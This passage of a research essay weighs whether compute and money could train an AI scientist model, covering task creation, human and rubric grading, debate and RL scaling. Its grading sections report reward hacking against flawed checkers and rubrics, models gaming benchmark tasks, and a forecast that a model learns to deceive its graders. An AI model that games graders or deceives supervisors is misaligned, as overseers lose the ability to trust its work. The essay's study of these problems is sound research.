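The philosopher Toby Ord found that a model of this kind fits METR's data reasonably well. The chance of completing a task falls to one half when the number of smaller challenges in it, *n*, is about 0.69 / *h*, where *h* is the chance of failing each one. At those odds, an AI model that fails 2 percent of the smaller challenges can complete a task made of about 34 of them, and one that fails 1 percent can complete a task made of about 69. So halving the failure rate doubles the time horizon, even if the AI model has learned nothing special about long projects.

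On this account, the failure rate keeps falling mainly because developers train on more examples of more kinds of challenge. Suppose that the failure rate *h* is proportional to *D*^−0.6, where *D* is the amount of relevant data and the exponent is invented for illustration. If data grows tenfold a year, the time horizon grows about fourfold, but if developers can only increase data fourfold a year, the horizon grows only 2.3-fold. Progress would then slow as data growth slowed. Each new field would also need its own examples, since practice at software would help only a little with medicine.

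This would be fairly good news for Magma, which can buy examples. But Ord's model only describes how failures add up over a task, not whether they became rarer because of data, larger models or better training methods. All three improved over the same period, so performance would correlate with any of them. Models also do better when they reason for longer, without any new training data. Data is a plausible explanation for much of the trend, but testing it would require knowing what relevant data each model was trained on, which developers don't publish.

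### Work that is hard to list

Barber and Denain call the creation of tasks and environments a key bottleneck, and buyers and sellers of tasks agree that quality is hard to maintain at scale. Foody sees a great deal left to do, because the United States alone has more than 800 occupations, each with kinds of work on which nobody has yet evaluated models. If making tasks is what holds AI back, companies can keep covering more of this work with familiar methods, though doing so is expensive.

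The opposing view is that the most valuable work can't be listed in advance. Foody concedes part of this by pointing out that an agent needs to know how a particular company does a job as well as how people generally do it. Research is even harder to list, because a scientist often learns halfway through a project that the original question was a bad one, and working out a better question is a large part of the job. Sutton's preference for systems that keep learning as they act also fits this view, because such systems would not depend on someone having foreseen the problem.

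Cost alone is a weaker objection than it might seem. Suppose an expert paid $100 an hour solves each task to confirm that it is possible. Suppose also that each attempt at an eight-hour task uses Mechanize's assumed 500,000 tokens, and that token use rises in proportion to task length.

| Time an expert needs | Expert's solution | Compute for five runs | Total for 10,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
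| 8 hours | $800 | $2,400 | $32 million |
| 1 month (160 hours) | $16,000 | $48,000 | $640 million |
| 1 year (2,000 hours) | $200,000 | $600,000 | $8 billion |

These totals leave out the cost of designing and grading the tasks, and a leading scientist would charge more than $100 an hour. Even so, a large AI company could afford thousands of month-long tasks today, and Magma could afford the year-long ones. In all three rows, compute costs more than the expert. Time is a more serious problem than money for year-long tasks, because a person needs a year to check one, and by then the model may have improved so much that the task no longer suits it.

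Cotra's premise about money looks right for the supply of tasks in software, mathematics and ordinary office work. Developers already get large numbers of usable tasks from these fields for far less than they spend on compute, and they can make many more automatically. A well-run organisation for checking the tasks is the main thing that money can't buy quickly.

AI research is among the easier kinds of scientific research to turn into tasks, because the experiments run on computers. The NanoGPT speedrun, for example, already serves as an RL environment. But somebody else has chosen the goal of such tasks, so a model that trains on them gets little practice at deciding what is worth investigating.

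In Cotra's main forecast, developers train on the experience of systems already in use, so nobody would have to write down every problem in advance. People give models real, unfinished problems at work every day, which provides an enormous supply of starting points for tasks. But few of those projects come with a reliable judgement of how well the model did.

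## Grading the answers

A person, a program or another model can make that judgement. People can grade almost anything, but they are paid by the hour. A program costs almost nothing to run, but somebody has to write it, and it can only check what its author could specify. A model that follows written criteria costs more than a program and less than a person, and it makes its own mistakes.

### Learning a score from people

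The simplest way to use human judgement would be to have someone score every attempt. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, called this prohibitively expensive for systems that need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience. Their alternative was to learn a score from comparisons. With a language model, the steps are:

1. The model writes two answers to the same request.
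2. A person chooses the better one.
3. Developers use many such choices to train a reward model, which gives any answer a numerical score.
4. The reward model scores new attempts during RL.
5. As the model's answers change, people compare some of the new ones, and developers update the reward model.

A simple formula links the scores to the choices. The probability that a person prefers answer *a* to answer *b* is

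1 / (1 + exp(*r*(*b*) − *r*(*a*)))

where *r* is the learned score. If two answers have equal scores, each has an even chance of winning. An answer that scores one point higher should win 73 percent of the time, and one that scores three points higher should win 95 percent of the time. Training adjusts the reward model to make the choices people actually made as probable as possible. Christiano and colleagues also assumed that people choose at random 10 percent of the time, because they sometimes slip even when the better option is obvious.

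Once trained on a few judgements, the reward model can grade many attempts. To predict people's choices, it has to learn general features, such as whether an answer addresses the question, which it can also recognise in answers that nobody has compared. Scoring one more answer takes little compute. In the 2017 experiments, people gave feedback on less than 1 percent of what the agents did. Each comparison took 3 to 5 seconds, and about an hour of human time was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip.

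Comparing a language model's answers takes longer. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert puts the 2026 price of one human preference at between $1 and more than $10. A small contract costs around $500,000 and runs for about six weeks, and buyers expect to throw out much of the data in the early batches. Lambert also explains that comparisons work best when the answers come from the model being trained or a closely related one, so a developer can't buy one large set and keep using it.

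### What long tasks cost

The cost of human grading is the number of judgements, times the hours each one takes, times the hourly wage. At $100 an hour, it grows quickly:

| Judgements | Time for each | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 6 minutes | $1 million |
| 100,000 | 10 hours | $100 million |
| 10 million | 10 hours | $10 billion |

Ten million attempts is a plausible total. A developer would reach it with about 31,000 tasks by making 64 attempts at each task in each of five training runs. Grading every attempt by hand would take 100 million hours, or a year's work for 50,000 experts. Magma could afford the wages, but there may not be 50,000 people who can judge advanced work in the field it cares about.

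A learned score would cut the bill to the $100 million in the middle row if people still had to judge only 1 percent of the attempts. But that share would probably not be enough for ten-hour projects, which can go wrong in many more ways than the one- or two-second clips that people compared in 2017.

Grading times this long are realistic for research. *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) had AI agents try to reproduce the results of 20 machine-learning papers, and an expert needed tens of hours to grade one attempt. Doing the work takes an expert at least several days, so grading it was not much faster. Office work is easier to judge. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) collected tasks that take professionals seven hours on average, and experts needed a little over an hour to compare the finished work.

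### Programs that check answers

Grading with a program avoids most of this cost wherever someone can state exactly what counts as a right answer. A proof checker can verify every step of a formal proof, however long. Software tests are usually less complete, because they only cover the cases programmers thought to include.

*Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (METR, 2026) measured how much such tests miss. Four maintainers, the programmers who decide which changes go into a project, reviewed 296 changes written by AI agents, most of which had passed the automated tests. They did not know whether a person or an AI model had written each change. They would have rejected about half of the AI changes that passed, even after METR adjusted for inconsistency in their decisions. The adjustment was large because the maintainers accepted only 68 percent of a sample of human-written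 changes that their projects had adopted.

Some of the rejected changes were only badly written, but others broke other parts of the software or didn't fix the original problem. METR stresses that the agents had one attempt and no feedback, and that better prompting could probably remove many of the faults. The newest agent in the study also dates from late 2025, so the result is weak evidence about what agents can do now. It is much better evidence about the tests, because a developer who used them for training would have given full reward to many changes that experts would have rejected.

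Tests can also reject good work. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes the audit that found faults in most of the 138 tasks it covered. In 35.5 percent of them, the tests required a particular implementation, such as a function name that wasn't in the task description. Another 18.8 percent tested for features that weren't in the description. Three engineers had independently reviewed every task before OpenAI released the set, so even a grader that costs almost nothing to run can take a lot of skilled labour to get right.

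### Models that follow a rubric

For work that no program can check, developers often give a model a rubric, which is a list of criteria for a good answer. One of Lambert's examples is a request for five obscure artefacts for a museum exhibition. The rubric asks whether the answer names exactly five, whether each comes from a different culture and period, and whether the answer avoids irrelevant detail. The grading model judges each criterion separately. In a simple version, the score is

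(total weight of the criteria met) / (total weight of all the criteria).

If three criteria have weights of 5, 3 and 2, and an answer meets the first and the last, it scores 0.7. Shan and Shao (2026) point out in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* that scoring this way makes it easier to see why an answer scored badly. It also makes the reward depend on how the criteria are worded, so an ambiguous criterion can produce unreliable scores.

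Much of the human labour goes into writing the rubric. The *PaperBench* rubrics contain 8,316 pass-or-fail requirements, and each rubric took several weeks to write with one of the original paper's authors. A model could then grade an attempt for about $66, compared with $2,000 for 20 hours of an expert's time at $100 an hour. Grading ten million attempts at $66 each would still cost $660 million, but grading models are getting cheaper. Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, used a grader with 1.7 billion parameters to train a model on science questions. The trained model scored slightly higher than one trained with an 8-billion-parameter grader, which took 10.7 times as long to grade.

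On some work, a model grader also agrees with human experts almost as often as they agree with each other. Patwardhan and colleagues found that their automated grader agreed with experts 66 percent of the time, compared with 71 percent between experts.

### Errors that training exploits

An agreement rate of 71 percent sounds bad, but a company can pay to reduce random error. Suppose each expert independently recognises the better of two pieces of work with probability 0.824. Two experts will then agree with probability

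0.824² + 0.176² ≈ 0.71,

and a majority of three will be right about 92 percent of the time. This triples the wage bill. It also doesn't help if the graders share a bias. People tend to favour longer answers and answers that flatter them, as Lambert notes, and asking more people with the same tendency just confirms the mistake. His rule of thumb is that human feedback is noisy but has little bias, while AI feedback has less noise and more bias.

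RL makes bias worse because it reinforces whatever scores well. If a grader is too generous in some situation, attempts that exploit this score higher and become more common. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026), researchers trained a small model with deliberately flawed checkers while an exact checker recorded its true performance. In every repetition, training with one over-generous checker produced a worse model than training with the exact checker, although the difference was not always statistically significant.

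Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) saw the same thing with rubrics in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a model on medical and scientific questions with either a weak grader or a strong one, and checked the results with a panel of three leading models. With the weak grader, the training score kept rising while the panel's score levelled off. In the medical run, all three panel models rejected 39 percent of the criteria the model had newly gained credit for near the start, and 65 percent by the end. Often the answer met only part of a criterion or was just on the right topic. With the strong grader, the rejection rate stayed between 15 and 21 percent.

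Even the strong grader could not make up for what the rubric left out. Judges who used the rubric preferred the trained model, but judges who rated answers without it preferred the original. Training had made the answers more complete but less accurate and less concise.

These weaknesses are common. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) reports that three leading models, when asked to look for ways to game 1,860 benchmark tasks, succeeded on 22 percent of them. Blocking one exploit can leave others open, so a developer has to keep paying for repairs as the model in training gets better at finding flaws.

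### Can better graders be bought?

Some people expect money and better models to solve the problem of grading. Model graders have improved. On a test of the *PaperBench* graders, where random guessing scores 0.49, GPT-4o-mini scored 0.59, GPT-4o scored 0.73 and o1 scored 0.84. In the rubric experiments, the strong grader gave about a seventh as many incorrect credits as the weak one. Recognising good work is also usually easier than producing it, so a model may be able to grade work that is somewhat better than its own. A company can save its experts for disputed cases, and can test some results directly by simulating a chip design or running a proposed training method. If this view is right, grading is expensive but doesn't require a discovery.

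But the model in training improves too. A company with the most capable model has no stronger one to use as a grader, and a grader that resembles the trained model may miss the same mistakes. Lambert thinks people remain essential at the frontier of capability and for establishing which answers are right. Direct tests can also be slow. An engineer can find out today whether a program runs faster, but finding out whether a research programme was worth starting may take years.

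Others think that known methods will stop working once models produce work that experts can't judge. They hope to use AI systems to help the judge, and have proposed several ways of doing it:

- In debate, two AI models argue for different answers, and a person decides who has the better case. The person might never find the flaw in a 200-page analysis, but could check a specific flaw that one debater points out.
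- In amplification, a person splits a hard question into easier ones and gives them to AI assistants. Developers train a model to produce the combined answer directly, and that model becomes the assistant for harder questions.
- In recursive reward modelling, as *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) describes it, learned graders supervise other learned graders, in a hierarchy that ultimately rests on human judgement.

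Cotra expects her baseline to include simple versions of these ideas, such as letting a grader ask an AI model questions. She left out the advanced versions, which would reliably keep models from deceiving their supervisors.

In theory, a debate with enough rounds could let a judge of limited ability certify answers to any problem in PSPACE, a class that computer scientists believe contains problems far harder than the judge could solve or check alone. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) argues that a useful theory has to start from what models can learn, because this result covers the hardest cases of such problems, which no AI system is likely to solve.

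Experiments on debate have given mixed results. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, 2025) reports that debate improved people's accuracy on contested claims about COVID-19 and climate change by 4 to 10 percent, compared with advice from a single AI model. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) reports that debate helped weaker AI judges on code and logic problems only when the critic was better than the judge at spotting wrong answers and the judge checked the critic's claims. A single critique gave most of the benefit, which helps a company that wants a cheap method now.

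There is less evidence on debate as a training method. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) mentions one experiment in which debate training improved mathematical reasoning but also taught the debaters to exploit the judge, and another in which it reduced reward gaming. *Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization* raises the concern that models will become persuasive faster than they become accurate on questions that are hard to check.

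If Magma needs a reliable version of debate, it probably needs a discovery. Researchers published the basic idea in 2018, so Magma can use it, but nobody has yet shown that it keeps grading reliable on work beyond the judge's expertise. Magma may not need reliable debate to reach its target, because the scientist model only has to do what human scientists can do, and scientists already judge each other's work, although slowly and inconsistently.

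A model can also become capable despite flawed grading. Cotra expects human graders' systematic errors to teach Alex to deceive them, but she still expects Alex to become an excellent scientist. This is plausible, since a model would have to understand the subject well to consistently fool expert reviewers. However, Magma might get little useful research from a model that had learned to make weak results look convincing.

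Cotra's premise about money therefore looks weaker for grading than for making tasks. Money can buy reliable grades in mathematics and other work with quick, thorough tests, and rougher grades for office work and for research that experts can assess from the finished product. The choice of what to investigate is the hardest thing to grade, because experts disagree about it and the evidence arrives late, which hiring more graders would not speed up.

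## What gradient-based training gets out of tasks and scores

Tasks and graders help Magma only if training can turn them into skill. Pretraining and RL both use gradient descent, but a passage of text gives it far more information than a score does.

### The two updates

In pretraining, each step changes the parameters by the rule

θ ← θ − η ∇*L*

where θ stands for all of the parameters, *L* is the loss on a batch of text, and η is the learning rate. The gradient, ∇*L*, contains one number for each parameter: how fast the loss would rise if that parameter increased. Moving the parameters the opposite way makes the loss fall.

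Each token of training text corrects a model's predictions for every token in its vocabulary. Suppose a chemistry passage gives W as the symbol for tungsten, but the model gave T a probability of 0.6 and W only 0.3. The model computes these probabilities from a raw score for each token. Gradient descent pushes the score for W up with a strength of 0.7, the amount by which its probability fell short of 1. It pushes the score for T down with a strength of 0.6 and the scores for all other tokens down slightly. To do this, the algorithm works backwards through the network to find how each parameter contributed to the scores.

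In RL there is no text to copy, so the model has to produce its own attempts. For a group of *G* attempts at one task, a simple version of the rule is

θ ← θ + η (1/*G*) Σ (*r*ᵢ − *r̄*) ∇ log π(*y*ᵢ)

where π(*y*ᵢ) is the probability the model gave to attempt *y*ᵢ, *r*ᵢ is the attempt's score, and *r̄* is the group's average score. If 4 of 16 attempts pass, the average is 0.25, so each success gets a weight of +0.75 and each failure gets −0.25. Apart from these weights, this is the pretraining update applied to the model's own writing.

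The same weight applies to every token in the attempt, so a mistake that the model later corrected counts as much as the step that solved the problem. Useless steps also appear in failed attempts, so their effects tend to cancel out, but only over many attempts.

### Why RL needs a strong starting model

A pass-or-fail result carries very little information. If a model succeeds with probability *p*, the average information in one result is

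−*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*) bits.

| Chance of success | Information per attempt |
|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 1 bit |
| 1 in 10 | 0.47 bits |
| 1 in 100 | 0.08 bits |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.01 bits |
| Zero | 0 bits |

If the model succeeds in 1 of 100 attempts, the success is quite informative (6.6 bits), but the 99 failures add little because they were expected. If the model never succeeds, every score equals the average, so every attempt gets zero weight and the model doesn't change.

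In pretraining, a loss of 0.90 is about 1.3 bits per token. A passage of 16,000 tokens therefore contains around 21,000 bits that the model failed to predict, while a pass-or-fail attempt of the same length gives it at most one bit. This comparison overstates pretraining's advantage, since some of those 21,000 bits are noise that no model could learn, and one bit about whether a proof works may be worth more than many bits about an author's choice of words. A grader can also provide more than one bit by scoring each rubric item separately, but the difference is still enormous.

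Developers pretrain models before reinforcement learning because an untrained model would almost never produce a success to reinforce. With a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens, it would write a particular ten-token answer about once in 10⁵³ attempts. Programs that learn Go by playing against themselves can start from random play because every game has a winner, which gives them successes to reinforce.

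Once a model sometimes succeeds at a task, RL can improve it a great deal without a teacher model. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) describes a model whose developers avoided AI-written text in pretraining and didn't distil from other companies' models. The model had seen no examples of long reasoning when RL began. After thousands of RL steps, it scored 97.0 percent on the 2025 AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition for school students, and was competitive with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 on a wide range of benchmarks.

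That makes it a cleaner test of the resources claim than the K2 flagship, which learned from stronger models. By the usual rule, pretraining took about

6 × 34.7 billion × 33.6 trillion ≈ 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP,

roughly a seventieth of the compute behind Grok 4. The design combines mostly published components. But a competition mathematics score is much easier to reach than the scientist model.

### What more RL compute achieves

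Until 2025, outsiders had little idea how RL for language models improved with compute. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours finding out. They mostly trained a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems with checkable answers, and tested it on 1,000 problems they had held back. The success rate followed an S-shaped curve:

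*R*(*C*) = *R*₀ + (*A* − *R*₀) / (1 + (*C*ₘ / *C*)ᴮ)

Here *R*₀ is the starting success rate, *A* is the ceiling, *C* is the RL compute, *C*ₘ is the compute that gives half of the possible gain, and *B* controls the curve's steepness. If *B* is 1, a developer gets half of the possible gain at *C*ₘ, three-quarters at three times that compute, and nine-tenths at nine times, so any further compute can add at most the remaining tenth.

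When the team fitted the curve to the first half of a 100,000-hour run, it closely predicted the second half. Three repeated runs suggested that the estimated ceiling was accurate to within about 0.02.

The ceiling applies to a fixed model and a fixed set of problems, and several changes raised it:

- Computing the final layer's scores at higher numerical precision raised the estimated ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61 in the basic setup. The software that wrote the attempts and the software that computed the updates had been giving slightly different probabilities.
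- Some versions of the update rule had clearly higher ceilings than others.
- Letting the model write up to 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 slowed early progress but led to a better final result.
- A larger model overtook the 8-billion-parameter one with a sixth of its RL compute.

Many other choices mainly affected how fast the model approached its ceiling. The final recipe combined methods that other groups had already published, so finding it took many experiments but no new algorithm. This suits Magma fairly well, although its researchers would have to notice when a run was heading for a low ceiling.

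Results from larger or more varied training are less consistent. Meta reported in April 2026 that the success rate of its Muse Spark model kept rising in proportion to the logarithm of the number of RL steps, which implies a steady gain from each doubling of steps, with no sign yet of a ceiling. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared a logarithmic curve with an S-curve by training models to step 200 and then continuing to step 350. A model trained on mathematics stayed closer to the logarithmic curve, while one trained on mathematics and code levelled off as the S-curve predicted. Both curves had fitted the first 200 steps almost perfectly, so a good early fit doesn't show how far the gains will continue.

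### Longer reasoning

Toby Ord argued more pessimistically in October 2025 that most of the benefit of RL comes from teaching models to reason for longer, which a company then has to pay for every time someone uses the model.

Ord's argument starts from charts that OpenAI published with its first reasoning models. On competition mathematics, letting o1 reason for about 100 times as long raised its score from roughly 20 to 80 percent. A similar gain from RL, from about 26 to 88 percent, took a 10,000-fold increase in RL compute between early o1 and o3. Ord concludes that using ten times as much RL compute helps about as much as letting the model reason for three times as long.

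This was still a bargain at first, because RL used so little compute compared with pretraining. If RL costs 1 percent as much as pretraining, ten times more RL raises the total training bill by only 9 percent. But if the two stages cost the same, ten times more RL multiplies the total by

(1 + 10) / (1 + 1) = 5.5.

xAI suggested in July 2025 that Grok 4 had reached this point. Ord estimates that another improvement as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would take about a million times more RL compute, which nobody could supply.

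Redwood Research's *Most recent progress probably isn't from unsustainable inference scaling* disputes how much of the progress depends on increasingly expensive reasoning. A commenter on the post suggested checking whether the cost of running models on METR's tasks has doubled faster than the length of the tasks they can complete. If cost has grown more slowly, higher spending can't explain most of the gain.

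Ord seems right that much of the models' improvement came from reasoning for longer. The million-fold estimate is much less certain, because it extends a trend from one company's models on one kind of test and assumes that developers keep using RL about as inefficiently as before. Khatri and colleagues' larger model outperformed their smaller one with a sixth of the RL compute, so better pretraining can reduce the RL compute needed. Ord's forecast of a slowdown also hasn't been fairly tested. Progress continued in 2026, but OpenAI's pretraining loss fell sharply that year, so RL didn't have to produce the gains alone. Ord has since said that any appreciable slowdown is more likely from 2027.

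Expensive reasoning would also hurt Magma less than it hurts a company with hundreds of millions of users. If a model could do a scientist's work, Magma could pay a few hundred dollars a day to run it and still spend less than it would on a scientist.

### Comparing the stages

Kaplan's comparison of OpenAI's models helps separate what the two stages contributed. The score on Anthropic's capability index rose by 22 points from GPT-4o to o3 with almost no change in pretraining loss, while GPT-4.5's lower loss brought a gain of only 10. Faisal reports a smaller rise, from 130 to 133 to 140, across Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, which also had nearly equal losses.

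The 22 points include the benefit of longer reasoning, so they don't measure how much the model would have improved if it had to answer immediately. The Claude scores fit Ord's account, because the biggest step came with 3.7 Sonnet, the first of the three that could reason at length. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) adds that Anthropic obtained the index scores with different test settings. The different settings make a three-point gap hard to interpret, but they probably can't explain a 22-point gap.

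GPT-4.5's reputation as a failure is somewhat unfair. Transformer's *Is AI progress slowing down?* notes that it scored 69 percent on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, compared with 49 percent for GPT-4o. It looked disappointing because reasoning models had already improved more for less money. Bob McGrew, formerly OpenAI's chief research officer, concluded that pretraining wasn't the best use of compute in 2025 but would become worthwhile again once the easy gains from reasoning ran out. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, OpenAI used less pretraining compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, partly because it was short of chips.

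OpenAI's Pachocki, by contrast, argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that pretraining creates a model's abilities and that RL and other techniques draw them out, as they did with GPT-4's written reasoning. The timing of OpenAI's mathematics results also supports this view. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports that the company had been giving its models open problems for more than a year, but the groundbreaking results began only after it switched to a model with a loss of about 0.76. Pachocki expects further abilities to appear at losses between 0.70 and 0.68, but doesn't know what they will be.

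OpenAI's post-training had presumably improved during that year too, so the switch isn't a clean experiment. But both sides could be right. Kaplan says that loss tends to put a lower bound on a model's capability but no upper bound. A better pretrained model succeeds more often before RL starts, which gives RL more successes to reinforce. A company that wanted the scientist model would probably have to scale up both pretraining and RL.

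### New abilities or better odds

If RL only draws out existing abilities, then a pretrained model should already be able to solve the same problems, given enough tries. Researchers test this with Pass@*N*, the chance that at least one of *N* attempts succeeds:

1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ

Cheng and colleagues usually found that RL on mathematics raised a model's chance of solving a problem in one attempt but lowered its chance of solving it at least once in 1,024 attempts. Suppose, for example, that a model starts with a success rate of 50 percent per attempt on half the problems in a test and 0.5 percent on the other half. RL raises the first rate to 90 percent but cuts the second to 0.01 percent, because the model now more often uses methods that don't suit the harder problems. Its average success rate on one attempt rises from 25 to 45 percent, but the share of problems it can expect to solve at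 least once in 1,024 attempts drops from almost 100 percent to 55 percent.

Training can also increase the share of problems a model solves when it gets many attempts. On BoxNet, a planning puzzle that the pretrained model rarely solved, training on mathematics raised one model's success rate from 3.8 to 9.9 percent with a single attempt and from 34 to 51 percent with 1,024 attempts.

After RL, the model used fewer distinct strategies for each question, 2.66 on average instead of 3.24. But 12.7 percent of its answers used a strategy that hadn't appeared in any of the pretrained model's 16 answers to the same question. Some of these strategies would probably have turned up in a larger sample, so this doesn't prove that RL invented them.

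In practice, the distinction matters less than it seems. A model that succeeds once in 1,000 attempts needs about 700 attempts for an even chance of at least one success, and someone then has to find the right answer among them. That is easy if a program can check the answers, but it would be hopeless in most research, so raising the success rate to 50 percent would make the model useful there for the first time. The distinction matters more for problems that need a strategy the pretrained model would essentially never try, because RL then has nothing to reinforce.

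### Skill on other kinds of task

Cotra's second premise holds only if training on many tasks produces skill on tasks the model hasn't seen. Skill clearly carries over to new problems of the same kind. Khatri and colleagues' models improved on problems held back from training and on a separate mathematics competition, and Meta's model improved smoothly on tasks outside its training set. AI systems have also proved theorems that had no known proof, so those proofs can't have been used as worked examples.

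Transfer between fields is less reliable. Cheng and colleagues trained Alibaba's Qwen model and Google's Gemma model, one from each family, on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. Both got better at mathematics, but on many tests of coding, knowledge and planning, one improved while the other got worse. Adding 5,000 coding problems to the Qwen model's training helped with code but not everywhere.

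Training the models to imitate worked solutions did more damage than RL. The Gemma model got worse on every test outside mathematics. The solutions came from a larger Qwen model, which may be why they suited the smaller Qwen model better than Gemma. The imitation runs also used a learning rate 50 times higher than the RL runs, so imitation itself may not explain all of the damage. Earlier work that Cheng and colleagues cite also found that RL transfers more broadly than imitation.

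These experiments used small models and one or two subjects, while Cotra's Alex would train on tasks from many fields. They are therefore better evidence against expecting training on mathematics alone to improve other skills than against her approach. Current developers don't seem to rely on broad transfer, though. Microsoft AI trained separate specialists for science and mathematics, for coding with tools, and for helpfulness and safety before combining them, much as the K2 Team did.

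Trends across many models give a similar picture. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its broad index grew almost twice as fast after April 2024 as before. This only roughly matches the arrival of reasoning models, since OpenAI didn't release its first one until September. The blogger nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that each company seems to have sped up just once. OpenAI's rate roughly doubled in 2024, and Anthropic's in late 2025. Nostalgebraist suggests the obvious explanation is that each company had started using RL for reasoning on a large scale. If so, scaling up RL produced a lasting increase in the pace of progress, at least on the skills the index covers.

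Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found the same speed-up in three of four measures of progress: its broad index, METR's time horizons and a collection of mathematics tests. On these, reasoning models improved roughly two to three times as fast as other models. The fourth measure, based on a benchmark called WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration. WeirdML gives models five tries to submit working machine-learning code, without outside tools, and developers hadn't focused their RL on that kind of work. Epoch AI also had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so it could easily have missed a change.

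The three measures that sped up mostly cover programming and mathematics, where programs can check the answers. Naam finds a similar gap outside benchmarks. The length of task that OpenAI's agents could handle with 80 percent reliability in the company's own work grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than popular forecasts had implied.

The premise about new tasks therefore seems true for neighbouring tasks and doubtful for distant ones. Magma could solve much of this problem by paying for tasks in every field it cares about, so the supply of tasks and graders matters even more. Research judgement is the hardest case because it has few gradable tasks of its own, and skill at proofs or programming may not transfer to it.

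### Learning from a few experiences

Gradient descent on predictions and scores is behind models that prove long-open conjectures and find security flaws in major software. It remains a very slow way to learn any one thing. Each of Cheng and colleagues' RL runs used 200 steps, 512 problems per step and 16 attempts at each problem, or

200 × 512 × 16 ≈ 1.6 million attempts.

That is about 34 attempts at each problem in the set. A mathematics student might work through a few thousand problems in total, and may need to make a given mistake only once.

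Developers can't fix this just by making each update larger. One attempt contains the useful step along with thousands of irrelevant tokens, and a large update would reinforce all of them. It could also overwrite other skills. Small updates avoid both problems but have to be averaged over many attempts.

Models can learn quickly in a different way, from the text they are working with. If a user explains how a company names its files, the model can follow the rule straight away. Its parameters haven't changed, however, so it loses the rule once that text is gone. Developers get around this by letting models work with very long texts or keep notes for later. Notes work well for facts, such as which version of a program crashed, but a scientist's sense of which experiments are worth running, built up over years, is harder to write down.

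Someone who thinks resources are enough can reply that an individual copy doesn't need to learn quickly. If a million copies work on similar problems, the developer can collect their experiences and train the next version on all of them, as Cotra expects in her main forecast. This should work well for debugging or routine data analysis, where the same lessons recur. It is less promising for a new line of research, where a team may run ten expensive experiments a year and has to learn from each one.

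## Trading compute against research labour

So far Magma has been limited to published methods, but real companies also pay people to look for new ones. If spending on research reliably produced discoveries, it would matter much less whether the scientist model needs a new algorithm, because Magma could pay for its discovery too.

Research needs compute for experiments as well as labour. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites Epoch AI's estimate that experiments took about 90 percent of the compute OpenAI spent on research and development in 2024, while final training runs took 10 percent.

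Compute and research labour can grow at different rates. According to estimates collected by Cunningham and colleagues, the world's stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year, while staff numbers at leading companies grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025. AI could soon supply far more research labour than any company could hire. How much that would help depends on how well labour can make up for a shortage of compute.

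### Elasticity of substitution

The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input can replace another. If researchers' pay rises by 1 percent relative to the price of compute, and a company responds by using 2 percent more compute per researcher, the elasticity is 2. An elasticity above 1 means the inputs are good substitutes, and one near 0 means each is useless without the other.

Economists often write research effort as

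*R* = [*a* *L*ᵖ + (1 − *a*) *E*ᵖ]^(1/*p*)

where *L* is research labour, *E* is experiment compute, and *a* is the weight on labour. The elasticity is 1 / (1 − *p*). At an elasticity of exactly 1, where *p* is zero, the formula becomes *L*ᵃ *E*^(1 − *a*).

Suppose *a* is 0.5 and both inputs start at 1, so research effort is also 1. Labour then grows 100-fold while compute stays the same. With an elasticity of 2, *p* is 0.5 and

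*R* = (0.5 × 100^0.5 + 0.5)² = 5.5² ≈ 30.

With an elasticity of 0.5, *p* is −1 and

*R* = 1 / (0.5 / 100 + 0.5) ≈ 2.

| Elasticity | Research effort with 100 times the labour | Limit with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 30 | none |
| 1 | 10 | none |
| 0.9 | about 7.5 | about 500 |
| 0.5 | about 2 | 2 |

If the elasticity is below 1, a fixed amount of compute puts a ceiling on research effort. This is why people debating whether AI research could speed up without end pay so much attention to whether the elasticity is above or below 1. That threshold matters less to a company that just wants a lot more research. At 0.9 the ceiling is so high that the company would probably never notice it, but at 0.5 a hundredfold increase in labour would take the company close to the ceiling.

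If compute and research labour both grow 100-fold, research effort grows 100-fold at any elasticity. So the elasticity matters to Magma, which can pay for both, only when one of them is hard to get.

### Two estimates with opposite answers

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate the elasticity from what AI companies buy. They collected 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, and fitted

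ln(*E* / *L*) = σ ln(*w* / *r*) + constant

where *w* is pay, *r* is the price of compute and σ is the elasticity. Compute became much cheaper relative to staff over this period, and the companies used far more of it per employee. The fit gives an elasticity of 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34. At that value, a tenfold fall in the relative price of compute would lead a company to use about 380 times as much compute per employee. Labour and compute would then be very good substitutes.

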